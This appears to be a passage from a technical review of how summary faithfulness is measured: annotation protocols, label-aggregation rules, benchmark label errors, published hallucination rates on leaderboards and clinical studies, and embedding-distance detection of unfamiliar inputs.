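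A follow-up with four workers found the same thing for individual ratings. A worker's ratings with the article had a correlation of 0.40 with that worker's own ratings without it, but only 0.19 with other workers' ratings of the same summaries with the article. The workers were rating coverage, and faithfulness ratings depend less on taste. Still, someone who likes a fluent summary may well check it less carefully.

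### Asking smaller questions

Other protocols replace the overall rating with several narrower questions.

The simplest way to label faithfulness is to ask annotators for a yes or no on each summary sentence. In QAGS-C, the CNN/DailyMail part of the data released with the QAGS scoring method, three annotators judge whether the article supports each sentence, and the majority answer becomes the label.

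Annotators can also highlight the exact words that the source doesn't support, and they often label the type of error. For the hospital summary with the wrong length of stay, they would highlight "nine". This makes each label easy to check, since a second person can go straight to the highlighted words. But annotators who agree about the error may still mark different words, such as "nine", "nine days" or the whole clause, so a measure of agreement has to allow for partial matches.

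Liu and colleagues count matched content units instead. Their benchmark, RoSE, covers 28 systems and three datasets, and its labels come from two steps:

1. The researchers split each reference summary into short facts, called atomic content units.
2. Crowd workers who have passed a qualification test mark whether each unit is present in a system's summary.

If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of units from the reference and $\mathcal{A}_s$ is the subset present in summary $s$, the score is

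$$f(s, \mathcal{A}) = \frac{|\mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

The doctor's reference summary of the hospital letter might contain five units: the patient was in hospital, the stay lasted three days, she had pneumonia, she went home, and she had antibiotics. The near copy with "nine days" contains four of them, so it scores 0.8.

A summary can cover more units just by being longer, so Liu and colleagues also use a version of the score that penalizes summaries longer than the reference. This adjustment can change which system ranks higher. On CNN/DailyMail, GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and BRIO's averaged 70. GSum led by 44.5 to 44.0 (out of 100) on the raw score, but BRIO led by 37.2 to 34.9 after the adjustment.

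Workers largely agreed on whether a unit was present, with an alpha of 0.75. When workers from the same pool rated summaries from 1 to 5, alpha was between 0.22 and 0.35, depending on what they were shown. Asking narrow questions thus raised agreement considerably. But RoSE doesn't measure faithfulness. If a summary contained all five units and added that Mrs Hill had broken her leg, it would still score 1.0 before any adjustment for length. Workers in the second step also take the researchers' list of units as given, so the agreement figure leaves out any disagreement about how to write that list.

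### Long documents

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more, and 73% of them did not use human evaluation for those summaries. Of the 44 papers that used it, 33 had several annotators per summary, but only 12 reported how well the annotators agreed. Most of the 44 asked for one judgment of the whole summary.

Krishna and colleagues compared this with judging one short unit at a time, usually a clause. They used 120 summaries of science-fiction stories, which average about 5,200 words, and biomedical papers, which average about 3,100. Three people judged whether each unit was faithful, and an annotator's score for a summary was the share of units they judged faithful, much as in FActScore.

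The researchers then measured how much different annotators' scores for the same summary varied, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Whole summary at once | Unit by unit |
|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying allowed | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The lower spread makes comparisons between systems more precise, and both methods ranked the systems in the same order. However, the spread can be low even when annotators find different errors. If one annotator rejects units 1 to 5 of a 20-unit summary and another rejects units 6 to 10, both give it 75 points although they disagree about every error. Averaging over many units also lowers the spread by cancelling some random slips. The unit-by-unit method is probably still better, since it records which claims each annotator rejected.

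In a separate experiment, the researchers measured annotators' accuracy directly by planting errors, such as wrong names and negations, in 50 units of human-written summaries and mixing them with 50 unchanged ones. Annotators were right 93% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.71. Real errors may be harder to find, because these were deliberate changes to otherwise sound summaries.

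Document length affects the labeling of unsupported claims more than supported ones, because an annotator can confirm a claim from one passage but must search the whole document before calling it unsupported. Krishna and colleagues tested whether highlighting the source sentences most related to a claim would help, and found that overall it didn't. With automatic highlights, annotators were right 92% of the time and took a median of 48 seconds per unit, compared with 41 seconds without them. The highlights did save time on the first few units of a summary, before annotators knew the story. Annotators said highlights were least useful when the claim was wrong, and nearly all thought they needed to read the entire document first.

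The annotators earned $15 to $20 an hour. At roughly ten words per unit, a 227-word story summary has about 23 units. At the median of 41 seconds per unit, one annotator would take about 16 minutes, so three would cost around $12 to $16 per summary. This rough estimate is probably too low, since the median doesn't reflect how long the slowest units take.

Annotators have less work if they judge only half of a summary's units. Krishna and colleagues simulated this by giving each annotator a different random half. The resulting ranking of summaries had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking from full annotation, but the spread between annotators rose by 30% to 40%. Judging half the units is adequate for comparing systems that make many errors, but it is risky when a single error matters, because with three annotators that error has a one in eight chance of falling outside all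 of their halves.

Estimates of how much money model judges save can also be unreliable. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) puts the cost of scoring all 1,600 SummEval summaries with ChatGPT at $3.20, and estimates that human evaluation costs 10 to 20 times as much, or at most $64. At SummEval's crowd wage, $64 buys about five hours of work, or 12 seconds per summary if only one annotator scores each. That is too little time to check a summary against a news article, so the real difference must be much larger.

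### From ratings to one label

Most collections for testing checkers convert the original annotations into a single yes-or-no label per summary or claim, and the rules for doing this vary.

| Source of the labels | What annotators did | When the summary counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Rated consistency from 1 to 5 | All three experts gave a 5 |
| QAGS-C | Answered yes or no for each sentence | Every sentence has a majority of yes votes |
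| CLIFF | Marked unsupported words | Nobody marked an error |
| FRANK | Marked specific types of error | A majority found no error |

SummEval's rule labels a summary unfaithful whether its three expert ratings are 5, 5 and 4 or 1, 1 and 1. One expert's small reservation is enough to produce that label, and that expert's rating may be a mistake.

Suppose three experts each wrongly mark 5% of faithful summaries as unfaithful and miss the errors in 40% of unfaithful ones, and their mistakes are independent.

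| | All three must accept | Majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries with the wrong label | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| Unfaithful summaries with the wrong label | 6.4% | 35.2% |

The unanimous rule catches more errors than the majority rule, but it works poorly when errors are rare. If 900 of 1,000 summaries are faithful, it wrongly labels about 128 of them unfaithful. It also correctly labels 94 of the 100 unfaithful summaries, so most of the 222 summaries it labels unfaithful are actually faithful. A perfect checker would reject only 94 of those 222 and so appear to miss more than half the errors. Its balanced accuracy would be 71% under the unanimous rule and 94% under the majority rule.

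These error rates are invented, and SummEval's second round probably removed many wrong objections. But the example shows that a low score on a benchmark can come from the labelling rule rather than the checker. Researchers should therefore publish individual ratings so that others can try a different rule.

### Do annotators average?

Under the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspect that people who give one label to a whole summary still accept it if most of it is right.

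Let $s_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is faithful and 0 if it isn't. For a summary with $n$ sentences, the strict rule and the forgiving one correspond to two ways of combining these values:

$$\text{minimum} = \min_i s_i, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

If each faithful sentence scores 1 and each unfaithful sentence scores 0, a three-sentence summary with one error has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. The test compares how well human labels correlate with the minimum and with the mean. Given four three-sentence summaries with three, two, one and no faithful sentences, a strict annotator accepts only the first, while a forgiving one also accepts the second.

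| | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean |
|---|---|---|
| Strict annotator | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Forgiving annotator | 0.58 | 0.89 |

The benchmarks lack human labels for individual sentences, so Zhang and colleagues used five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to judge them. They also reviewed summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five.

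| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean | Models for which the mean fits better | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news) | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other (mostly not summaries) | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm (reports, papers, meetings) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval (news) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

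HaluEval has the clearest difference, but its labels can't show how people judge summaries because annotators didn't produce them. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that its creators assumed the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write a false summary for each article. The review instead found that many of the references contain unsupported text. Fabbri and colleagues had already noticed this in 2020, when their experts gave the references an average of only 4.47 for consistency because some included links and teasers for other articles.

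Of the other three benchmarks, only AggreFact-Other favours the mean over the minimum for all five models, and it is a poor test of the difference. In a sample of 25 items, the reviewer set aside 54% of the sentences as unclear or fragmentary. Only one item contained both faithful and unfaithful sentences, and only such items can distinguish the mean from the minimum.

Mistakes by the models can also make the mean look better than the minimum. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences. It will flag at least one sentence in 57% of wholly faithful eight-sentence summaries. Their minimum will drop to 0, while their mean stays around 0.9. The mean could therefore correlate better even if every annotator was strict.

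Zhang and colleagues address this with a proof that the test is valid as long as the models' error rate stays below a limit. They write that every model's error rate is below this limit even at the upper end of its margin of error, but their detailed figures contradict this. On AggreFact-CNN, the limit is 17.5%, and the upper ends of the models' margins are between 22% and 26%. On AggreFact-Other, three of the models also exceed the limit at the upper end. The proof also assumes that models wrongly accept sentences as often as they wrongly reject them, although they were instructed to reject a sentence when in doubt.

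About 60% of the labels in AggreFact-CNN come from three datasets, including CLIFF and FRANK, in which annotators marked specific errors instead of giving an overall impression. If a summary from these datasets has an undetected error, the annotators probably overlooked it rather than deciding that the rest was good enough.

The reviews are stronger evidence, at least that some "faithful" labels are wrong. One accepted summary said Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said that the manager was six games from the title. But the samples are tiny, and the reviewers were the paper's authors. The review page hid the models' verdicts, but reviewers could easily infer them because it asked for labels only on flagged sentences. Some confirmed errors are also fairly harmless, such as "CLICK HERE for all the latest Manchester United news". In AggreFact-CNN, only 2% of summaries labeled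 "faithful" were suspicious in the first place. The true share with errors could be higher, since all five models had to detect an error for it to count.

Zhang and colleagues avoided some of these problems in an additional experiment. They took about 10,000 sentences that people had labelled individually, used a model to split them into smaller claims, and repeated the test. The mean fitted the human labels better for all five models on both datasets. Reviewers confirmed an error in only nine of the 20 flagged sentences they checked, so false alarms probably explain part of this result too. But the confirmed cases show that someone judging a whole sentence can easily miss a detail. One sentence referred to Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, and another presented a proposal to provide land for housing as a decision.

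When annotators forgive or overlook errors, a strict checker that correctly flags those errors can score lower because it disagrees with the labels. Zhang and colleagues warn that ranking checkers by agreement with such labels may favor those that excuse the same errors people do.

### When models dispute the label

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, looked for both faithful summaries labelled unfaithful and unfaithful summaries labelled faithful. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the 235 summaries in QAGS-C and the 1,600 in SummEval. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words it found, if any. Two human adjudicators then reviewed cases in which the two models and the label didn't all agree: all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

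The most interesting cases are those where both models agreed with each other but not with the label.

| Verdict of both models | Adjudicators sided with them, QAGS-C | Adjudicators sided with them, SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 9 of 10 | 34 of 34 |
| Faithful | 6 of 11 | 21 of 29 |
| Total | 15 of 21 (71%) | 55 of 63 (87%) |

The adjudicators almost always accepted an error that both models reported, but they were less willing to clear a summary that the original annotators had rejected. We would expect this pattern if the annotators had missed real errors. SummEval's unanimous rule may also explain some of the 21 summaries that the adjudicators cleared, since a score of 4 from one expert was enough to label a summary unfaithful.

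The pattern is equally consistent with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an opinion one has just read. The adjudicators saw the original label without any explanation, alongside two models' detailed reasons. They were also the paper's first and last authors, and each worked from a personal definition of hallucination. If they still disagreed after discussion, the majority of five votes decided the case, counting their own two, the original label and the two models. When both models' labels differed from the original, one adjudicator's support gave the models a majority. The voting rule can't have affected many cases, since the adjudicators initially disagreed on only five in QAGS-C and 17 in SummEval.

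Much of their initial agreement, 88% on QAGS-C and 83% on SummEval, could also be due to chance. They ended up choosing "unfaithful" in 83% of the QAGS-C cases and 73% of the SummEval ones. If each had chosen it at random at those rates, they would have agreed 72% and 61% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement is about 0.57 on both datasets.

A fairer test would show some adjudicators only the article and the summary, and give others an equally detailed argument for the opposite verdict. If the adjudicators who saw no argument still agreed with the models' verdicts about as often, anchoring couldn't explain the result. Anchoring matters little for errors such as a wrong number, because anyone can check the models' reason against the article. It matters most when adjudicators have to judge how much the article implies.

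### Mistakes and real ambiguity

Annotators can disagree because one of them made a mistake or because the source leaves room for doubt. Krishna and colleagues count a claim as faithful if the source states it, logically entails it or "heavily" implies it. Zhang and colleagues prompted their models with a stricter definition, under which a claim is faithful only if the source directly supports it or it follows from the source by a trivial inference. Some claims therefore get different labels under the two definitions.

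The hospital letter offers some examples:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Mrs Hill spent nine days in hospital. | Wrong, since the letter gives three days |
| Mrs Hill was well enough to go home on Thursday. | Heavily implied, but not stated |
| Mrs Hill's antibiotics were not penicillin. | Likely, given her allergy, but the letter doesn't name the drug |

An annotator who accepts the first claim has made a mistake and would presumably admit it after rereading the letter. Two careful annotators could disagree about the other claims indefinitely. More detailed instructions can settle some of these cases, for example by ruling out any inference that needs medical knowledge. That makes the labels more consistent, but a doctor reading the summary may still disagree with them.

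Three votes are usually too few to separate mistakes from ambiguity. Suppose 80% of claims are clear and annotators get them wrong 10% of the time, while the other 20% are so ambiguous that each vote is like a coin toss. Annotators will split two to one on 27% of the clear claims and 75% of the ambiguous ones. Since clear claims are much more common, 59% of all split votes come from mistakes on clear claims. More votes would help, since a clear claim should have a large majority among ten annotators and an ambiguous one often won't. It is cheaper to ask the annotators who disagree to quote the passage that supports their view. If one of them can't find one, the disagreement probably came from a mistake.

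The case for keeping disagreement in the data is strongest for ambiguous claims. Atasoy and colleagues cite Barbara Plank, who argues that variation between annotators is often natural and that researchers should model it instead of suppressing it. If four out of ten careful readers think that a letter doesn't support a claim, a hospital may want to know that, and a yes-or-no label hides it. A checker that gives the claim a 60% chance of being supported reflects this split well, but a binary benchmark scores its answer only as right or wrong. Forcing a decision can also just reproduce the view of the most persuasive person in the discussion.

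The case for resolving disagreement is that many split votes come from mistakes. A vote for "nine days" is a misreading of the letter, and keeping it would teach a checker that the number is debatable. Someone also eventually has to decide whether to show a summary to a doctor. Atasoy and colleagues cite a study by Nahum and others in which re-annotating likely label errors substantially changed models' scores.

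A sensible compromise is to correct a label only when someone can point to evidence in the source, and otherwise to keep the split votes. Evaluators could then report a checker's accuracy separately for clear and disputed claims. This requires the individual votes, which are seldom available. Only two of the 44 papers with human evaluation in Krishna and colleagues' survey had released their raw annotations.

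## Measured faithfulness of current models

Published figures for unsupported content in recent models' summaries range from about 1% for short news articles to around half for clinical trials. The figures are based on different documents, definitions of an error and scorers, so the range is a poor guide to how much the models differ. Most of the figures are also from 2025 and don't cover the newest models.

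### XSum in 2020

The usual historical baseline comes from Maynez and colleagues, who picked 500 BBC articles at random from XSum's test set. Three trained annotators checked five one-sentence summaries of each article, four by neural systems and one by the journalist who wrote the article. A summary counted as hallucinated if it had at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported.

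| Summaries by | Misrepresents the article | Adds to the article | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTGen, which can copy words from the article | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| BERTS2S, the only pretrained system | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The journalists did no better than the systems overall because XSum uses each article's opening sentence as its summary, and that sentence often contains a name or date that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. Systems trained on such examples also learn to add details, but they lack the reporter's knowledge. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true. Only 34.7% of the BERTS2S summaries were faithful or factually correct.

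These systems were tested on the same kind of article they were trained on, so distribution shift can't explain the high rates. The training examples probably explain much of the added material, but not the misrepresentations, which were more than twice as common in the systems' summaries as in the journalists'.

Maynez and colleagues reasoned that if hallucination is a problem in one-sentence summaries, it must also be a problem in longer ones, which are harder to write. But it isn't necessarily as common in longer summaries. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* cites an analysis by Falke and colleagues of three other systems of the time, which summarized CNN/DailyMail articles. It found hallucinated content in 25% of summaries. The story highlights in CNN/DailyMail stay much closer to the article text, but the two studies also used different annotation rules, so the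 gap between their hallucination rates can't be attributed to the datasets alone.

### Two versions of the Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs the best-known ongoing measure. It asks many models to summarize the same documents and scores the summaries with its own detector, HHEM. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In late 2025, Vectara replaced the documents because the leading models' scores had clustered near the top.

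| | Old version, August 2025 | New version, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000 short texts, mostly from CNN/DailyMail | Over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens |
| Subjects | Mostly general news | Ten areas, including law, medicine, finance and technology |
| Scorer | HHEM-2.1 | Vectara's commercial HHEM |
| Refusals | Only the 831 documents that every model summarized count | Each model's rate covers the articles it summarized |

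The new prompt is also stricter. It forbids inference and outside knowledge, and it limits a summary to 20% of the original's length.

On the old documents, the best hallucination rates in Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* included 0.6% for AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B and 0.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, or about five and six summaries out of 831. Small differences at this level mean very little. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a rate of 1.4%, or about 12 summaries, and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1.9%, or about 16.

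Several models appear in both versions:

| Model | Old documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (original), 7.7% (May 2025 update) | Over 10% |

The rate for gpt-oss-120b at least quadrupled, while Flash-Lite's rise of 0.4 points is within sampling error. Flash-Lite ranked behind gpt-oss-120b on short news but had the lowest rate of all on the new articles. A company that used the old table to choose a summarizer for technical manuals could easily have chosen badly.

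Flash-Lite's result also limits how much of the increase false alarms can explain. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of its summaries, so at most 3.3% of them were faithful summaries flagged by mistake. The new articles alone therefore don't make HHEM flag faithful summaries at a high rate. It could still wrongly flag more summaries from other models, for example if they paraphrase more, since checkers of this kind tend to reject supported claims in unfamiliar wording. Vectara's announcement gives no human-checked accuracy for HHEM on the new articles, so the size of this effect is unclear.

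Vectara notes that many of the models above 10% are "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6%. But the old results show no consistent effect of reasoning. GPT-5 did better with more reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same rate with reasoning (4.5%) as without (4.4%), and the original DeepSeek-R1 did far worse than DeepSeek-V3 (14.3% against 3.9%). Reasoning may hurt only on long or difficult articles, but testing this would require comparing the same model with reasoning on and off on the new set.

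The two versions also treat refusals differently, which could affect the ranking. The old version calculated every model's rate on the same 831 documents, after removing any document blocked by even one model's content filter. In the new version, a model's rate can fall if it declines the hardest articles. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its main chart included only models that answered at least 95% of the articles. Even then, if a model answers 95% and hallucinates in 5% of those summaries, its rate over all the articles could have been anywhere from 4.75% to 9.75%, depending on what it would have written for the rest.

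Vectara's own researchers have looked for a better scorer because current detectors have limitations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes both the original leaderboard and this second project. Its judge, FaithJudge, is a language model that receives several human-annotated summaries of an article before it grades a new summary of the same article. According to *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), FaithJudge agrees with human labels much more closely than fine-tuned detectors do. The examples probably help by showing the judge which details of the article other models got wrong. But people have to annotate summaries of every article first, which would be very expensive for 7,700 articles.

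### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, uses different documents and a different scorer. It has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that the model must answer from that document alone. The requests include summaries, questions and rewriting tasks. Three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, grade each response, and the score is the average of their verdicts.

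Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental led the launch results with 83.6%, give or take 1.8 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 82.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 80.0%. Lenz, a claim-checking website, quotes these figures from a secondary account. The scores apply to whole responses, so 83.6% means that about one response in six failed, possibly because of a single claim. The scores therefore don't support the account's conclusion that roughly one in five to one in four factual claims fails verification.

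FACTS Grounding also counts an evasive answer as a failure, because a response has to address the request to pass. Suppose a model receives 100 documents, declines ten of them and writes five unfaithful summaries of the other 90. Its hallucination rate is 5/90, or 5.6%, by Vectara's newer method, while its score by the FACTS method is 85%. The remaining 15% includes the ten refusals, so subtracting a FACTS score from 100 doesn't give a hallucination rate. The two benchmarks also use different tasks and judges.

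Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of 0.7% on Vectara's old documents, and a closely related version failed 16.4% of the time on FACTS Grounding. The two tests have almost nothing in common except the model family, so the difference can't be confidently attributed to long, specialist documents. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a review of the wider FACTS suite, recommends caution about exact rankings and calls for replication by researchers without ties to an AI company.

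### What people look for

Human checkers often find problems that automatic scores aren't designed to detect. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than those in the originals. For example, a paper may report that a drug lowered blood pressure in a group of patients, while the summary states that the drug lowers blood pressure. All the summary's words have a basis in the paper, but its claim extends to people the researchers didn't study.

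DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of containing a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for human-written ones. Reading this odds ratio as a ratio of percentages would exaggerate the difference. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralized, it would imply about 55% for the models, which is less than three times as many.

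Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so a low score for invented facts doesn't rule out this problem. It also probably isn't specific to unfamiliar inputs, since published papers and press articles that simplify them are both common in pretraining data.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, examines a harder task, though the subject matter is familiar. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries reviewed about 3,000 answers to news questions by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. 31% had problems with sources, and 20% had major accuracy problems, including outdated information.

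The study's rate is much higher than the 1% or 2% found on news summaries, but these assistants had to find their own sources. An answer can faithfully summarize an old article and still name the wrong officeholder. The study is useful evidence of how reliable the assistants are for news, but it doesn't measure how often they summarize unfaithfully.

Clinical summaries are among the model outputs that people have checked most closely. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of model-written clinical text. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences (about 190) and classified 44% of those (about 84) as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment. The rate is per sentence, not per summary, which may explain why it seems very low next to the others.

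### Clinical-trial records

In July 2026, Williams also published his own evaluation, which used records from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials. He sampled 200 completed trials with posted results: 146 in oncology, 34 in mental health and 20 in type 2 diabetes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarized every trial for three audiences (healthcare providers, patients and payers such as insurers), producing 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. He prompted the models to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data.

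The scorer was DeBERTa-v3-small, a small, general-purpose entailment model. Given the whole trial record and one summary sentence, it estimated the probability that the record supported the sentence. The average probability across each summary's sentences was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini.

These numbers are so low that they seem more likely to result from a mismatch between the scorer and the task than from poor grounding. Taken literally, they mean that the record supports only a small minority of the sentences, and Williams concludes that most sentences are "only weakly grounded in the source record".

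- **Input length.** As Laban and colleagues found, some entailment models do much worse on whole documents than on pairs of sentences.
- **Truncation.** If a long record exceeded the scorer's input limit, the software may have cut off the end. The outcome results come last in Williams's list of the record's fields, so the scorer would have been missing exactly what it needed. He doesn't say how he handled long records.
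- **Admissions of missing data.** A model that obeyed the prompt might write "The record does not report side effects." This is faithful if the record has no such information, but an entailment model may well call it neutral because no passage states it.
- **Wording.** Summaries for patients replace technical terms with plain language, and a small general model may not know that the two mean the same.

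To check the scorer against human judgement, one annotator rated 51 summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six criteria. The average for unsupported claims was 1.55, the lowest of the six, which means the annotator found a clear violation in at least 45% of the summaries. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29 and the handling of statistics 2.73.

Across 51 summaries, the scorer's average had a correlation of 0.304 with the annotator's overall ratings (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53) and −0.058 with the ratings for unsupported claims (roughly −0.33 to 0.22). Both estimates are uncertain because the sample is small, but even the top of the second range would be a poor correlation. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.431 between an entailment model's scores and human judgements of faithfulness.

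Entailment models are supposed to distinguish supported claims from both contradicted and neutral ones, so a claim that the record never mentions should count as neutral and get a low entailment score. Williams is therefore wrong to explain the lack of correlation by saying that entailment measures only whether a claim is consistent with the source, so that a plausible invention gets a normal score. If this scorer gives plausible additions scores similar to those of supported claims, it is a bad choice for trial records, but other entailment models might do better.

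It would have been easy and useful to score sentences copied directly from the trial records, and the same sentences with a number or drug name changed. If the copied sentences also averaged 0.2, the low scores for the summaries would not be evidence of whether the summaries were faithful. Scoring a small set of news articles and summaries the same way would show how much of the problem is specific to clinical text.

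The study's main positive result relies on the same weak scorer. When Williams added related research abstracts to the prompts, the average entailment score rose by 0.0125 (p < 0.0001). With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a tiny change can be statistically significant, and the pairs aren't independent because nine come from each trial. More importantly, the scorer doesn't track unsupported claims, so a higher score isn't evidence that the summaries contain fewer of them.

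The human ratings are therefore the more informative part, though they come from a single annotator. They also seem to conflict with the sentence-level error rate of 1.47% in the study by Asgari and colleagues. If errors occurred independently at that rate, they would affect about 11% of eight-sentence summaries, far below 45%. The remaining gap may come from harder source material, a stricter definition of unsupported content, or both. Having the same clinicians label samples from both studies under one definition would separate these explanations.

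### Shift, length and difficulty

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The best available evidence on specialist and long documents comes from comparing articles within Vectara's new set, where the prompt and the scorer stay the same. Vectara classed 3,792 articles as low complexity and 3,939 as high complexity, and found consistently higher hallucination rates on the high-complexity articles. Rates also generally rose with article length.

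A complex text isn't necessarily unfamiliar to a model. One of Vectara's examples of a complex text, an explanation of how a processor's pins determine its boot mode, comes from a published technical manual that may well be in the training data of many models. One of its simple texts is a news article about panic attacks. A model could find the manual harder to summarize even if it had processed both texts many times in training.

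Longer summaries can also raise the rate simply because they contain more sentences that could be wrong. With 99.5% accuracy per sentence and independent errors, going from five sentences to twenty raises the share of summaries with an error from 2.5% to 9.5%, a rise almost as large as the minimum increase for gpt-oss-120b. Vectara's prompt caps summaries at a share of the original's length, so longer articles allow longer summaries. Reporting errors per claim as well as per summary would separate this effect from a real loss of accuracy on long inputs.

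The paired documents in FaithConflict come closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar content. A similar test for specialist documents could use two manuals from the same manufacturer, one published years before a model's training cutoff and the other for a device released after it. If the manuals matched in length and complexity and people checked the summaries, a higher error rate for the new device would be much better evidence of an effect of distribution shift than a difference in error rates between a news article and a manual.

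## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and withholding outputs

Selective generation means showing a model's output only when its predicted quality is high enough. For example, a service that summarizes documents has to decide whether to show each summary without a person checking it first. If the predicted quality is too low, the service hides the summary or turns the feature off for that document.

In 2022, Ren and colleagues ran their summarizer, fine-tuned on BBC articles from XSum, on two other news collections, CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom, and on three collections of informal text: Reddit stories (Reddit TIFU), forum discussions (ForumSum) and casual chats (SAMSum). They tested how well various scores could detect the unfamiliar documents and predict which summaries people would rate as poor.

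### Distance from the training data

Perplexity can be a poor warning signal for unfamiliar inputs, though it is easy to calculate from probabilities the model already computes. The model's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles tended to have lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles, so perplexity detected CNN/DailyMail articles with an AUROC of only 0.424, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. A stock sentence such as "All images are copyrighted" can be very probable under the model whatever the article is about.

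Ren and colleagues instead used the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent a text inside the model. Their model has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. The method works as follows:

1. Average the vectors that the encoder's final layer computes for the input tokens. This gives one input embedding $z$ per document. The decoder's final layer gives an output embedding in the same way.
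2. Fit a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the input embeddings of 10,000 XSum articles, and another to the output embeddings of their reference summaries.
3. For a new document, compute how far its embeddings are from these Gaussians.

The measure of distance is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

In one dimension this is $(z-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$, the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With many dimensions, $\Sigma$ also accounts for values that tend to rise and fall together.

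The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second, background Gaussian:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

The background for the input score comes from 10,000 pages of C4, a large collection of web text, and the background for the output score comes from summaries the model writes for such pages. These summaries contain the defects that unfamiliar text causes, so they differ more from the human-written BBC summaries.

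Subtracting helps because a document can be far from the average BBC article in ways that don't make it less like BBC news. These distances are invented:

| Document | Distance from BBC news | Distance from web text | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BBC article | 100 | 115 | −15 |
| BBC article on an odd subject | 140 | 160 | −20 |
| Chat transcript | 130 | 105 | 25 |

The plain distance ranks the odd BBC article as more unfamiliar than the chat. The relative distance corrects this, because the odd article is even further from ordinary web text than from the BBC articles. A negative relative distance means that a document fits the BBC articles better than it fits ordinary web text.

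The idea comes from a paper on classifiers, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021). They measured how far a set of similar but unfamiliar photographs was from a network's training photographs in each direction of the embedding space. The two sets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the most variation. They looked alike in the remaining directions, which still contributed a large part of the total distance and obscured the difference. Subtracting the background distance nearly cancelled the contribution of those remaining directions, and the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

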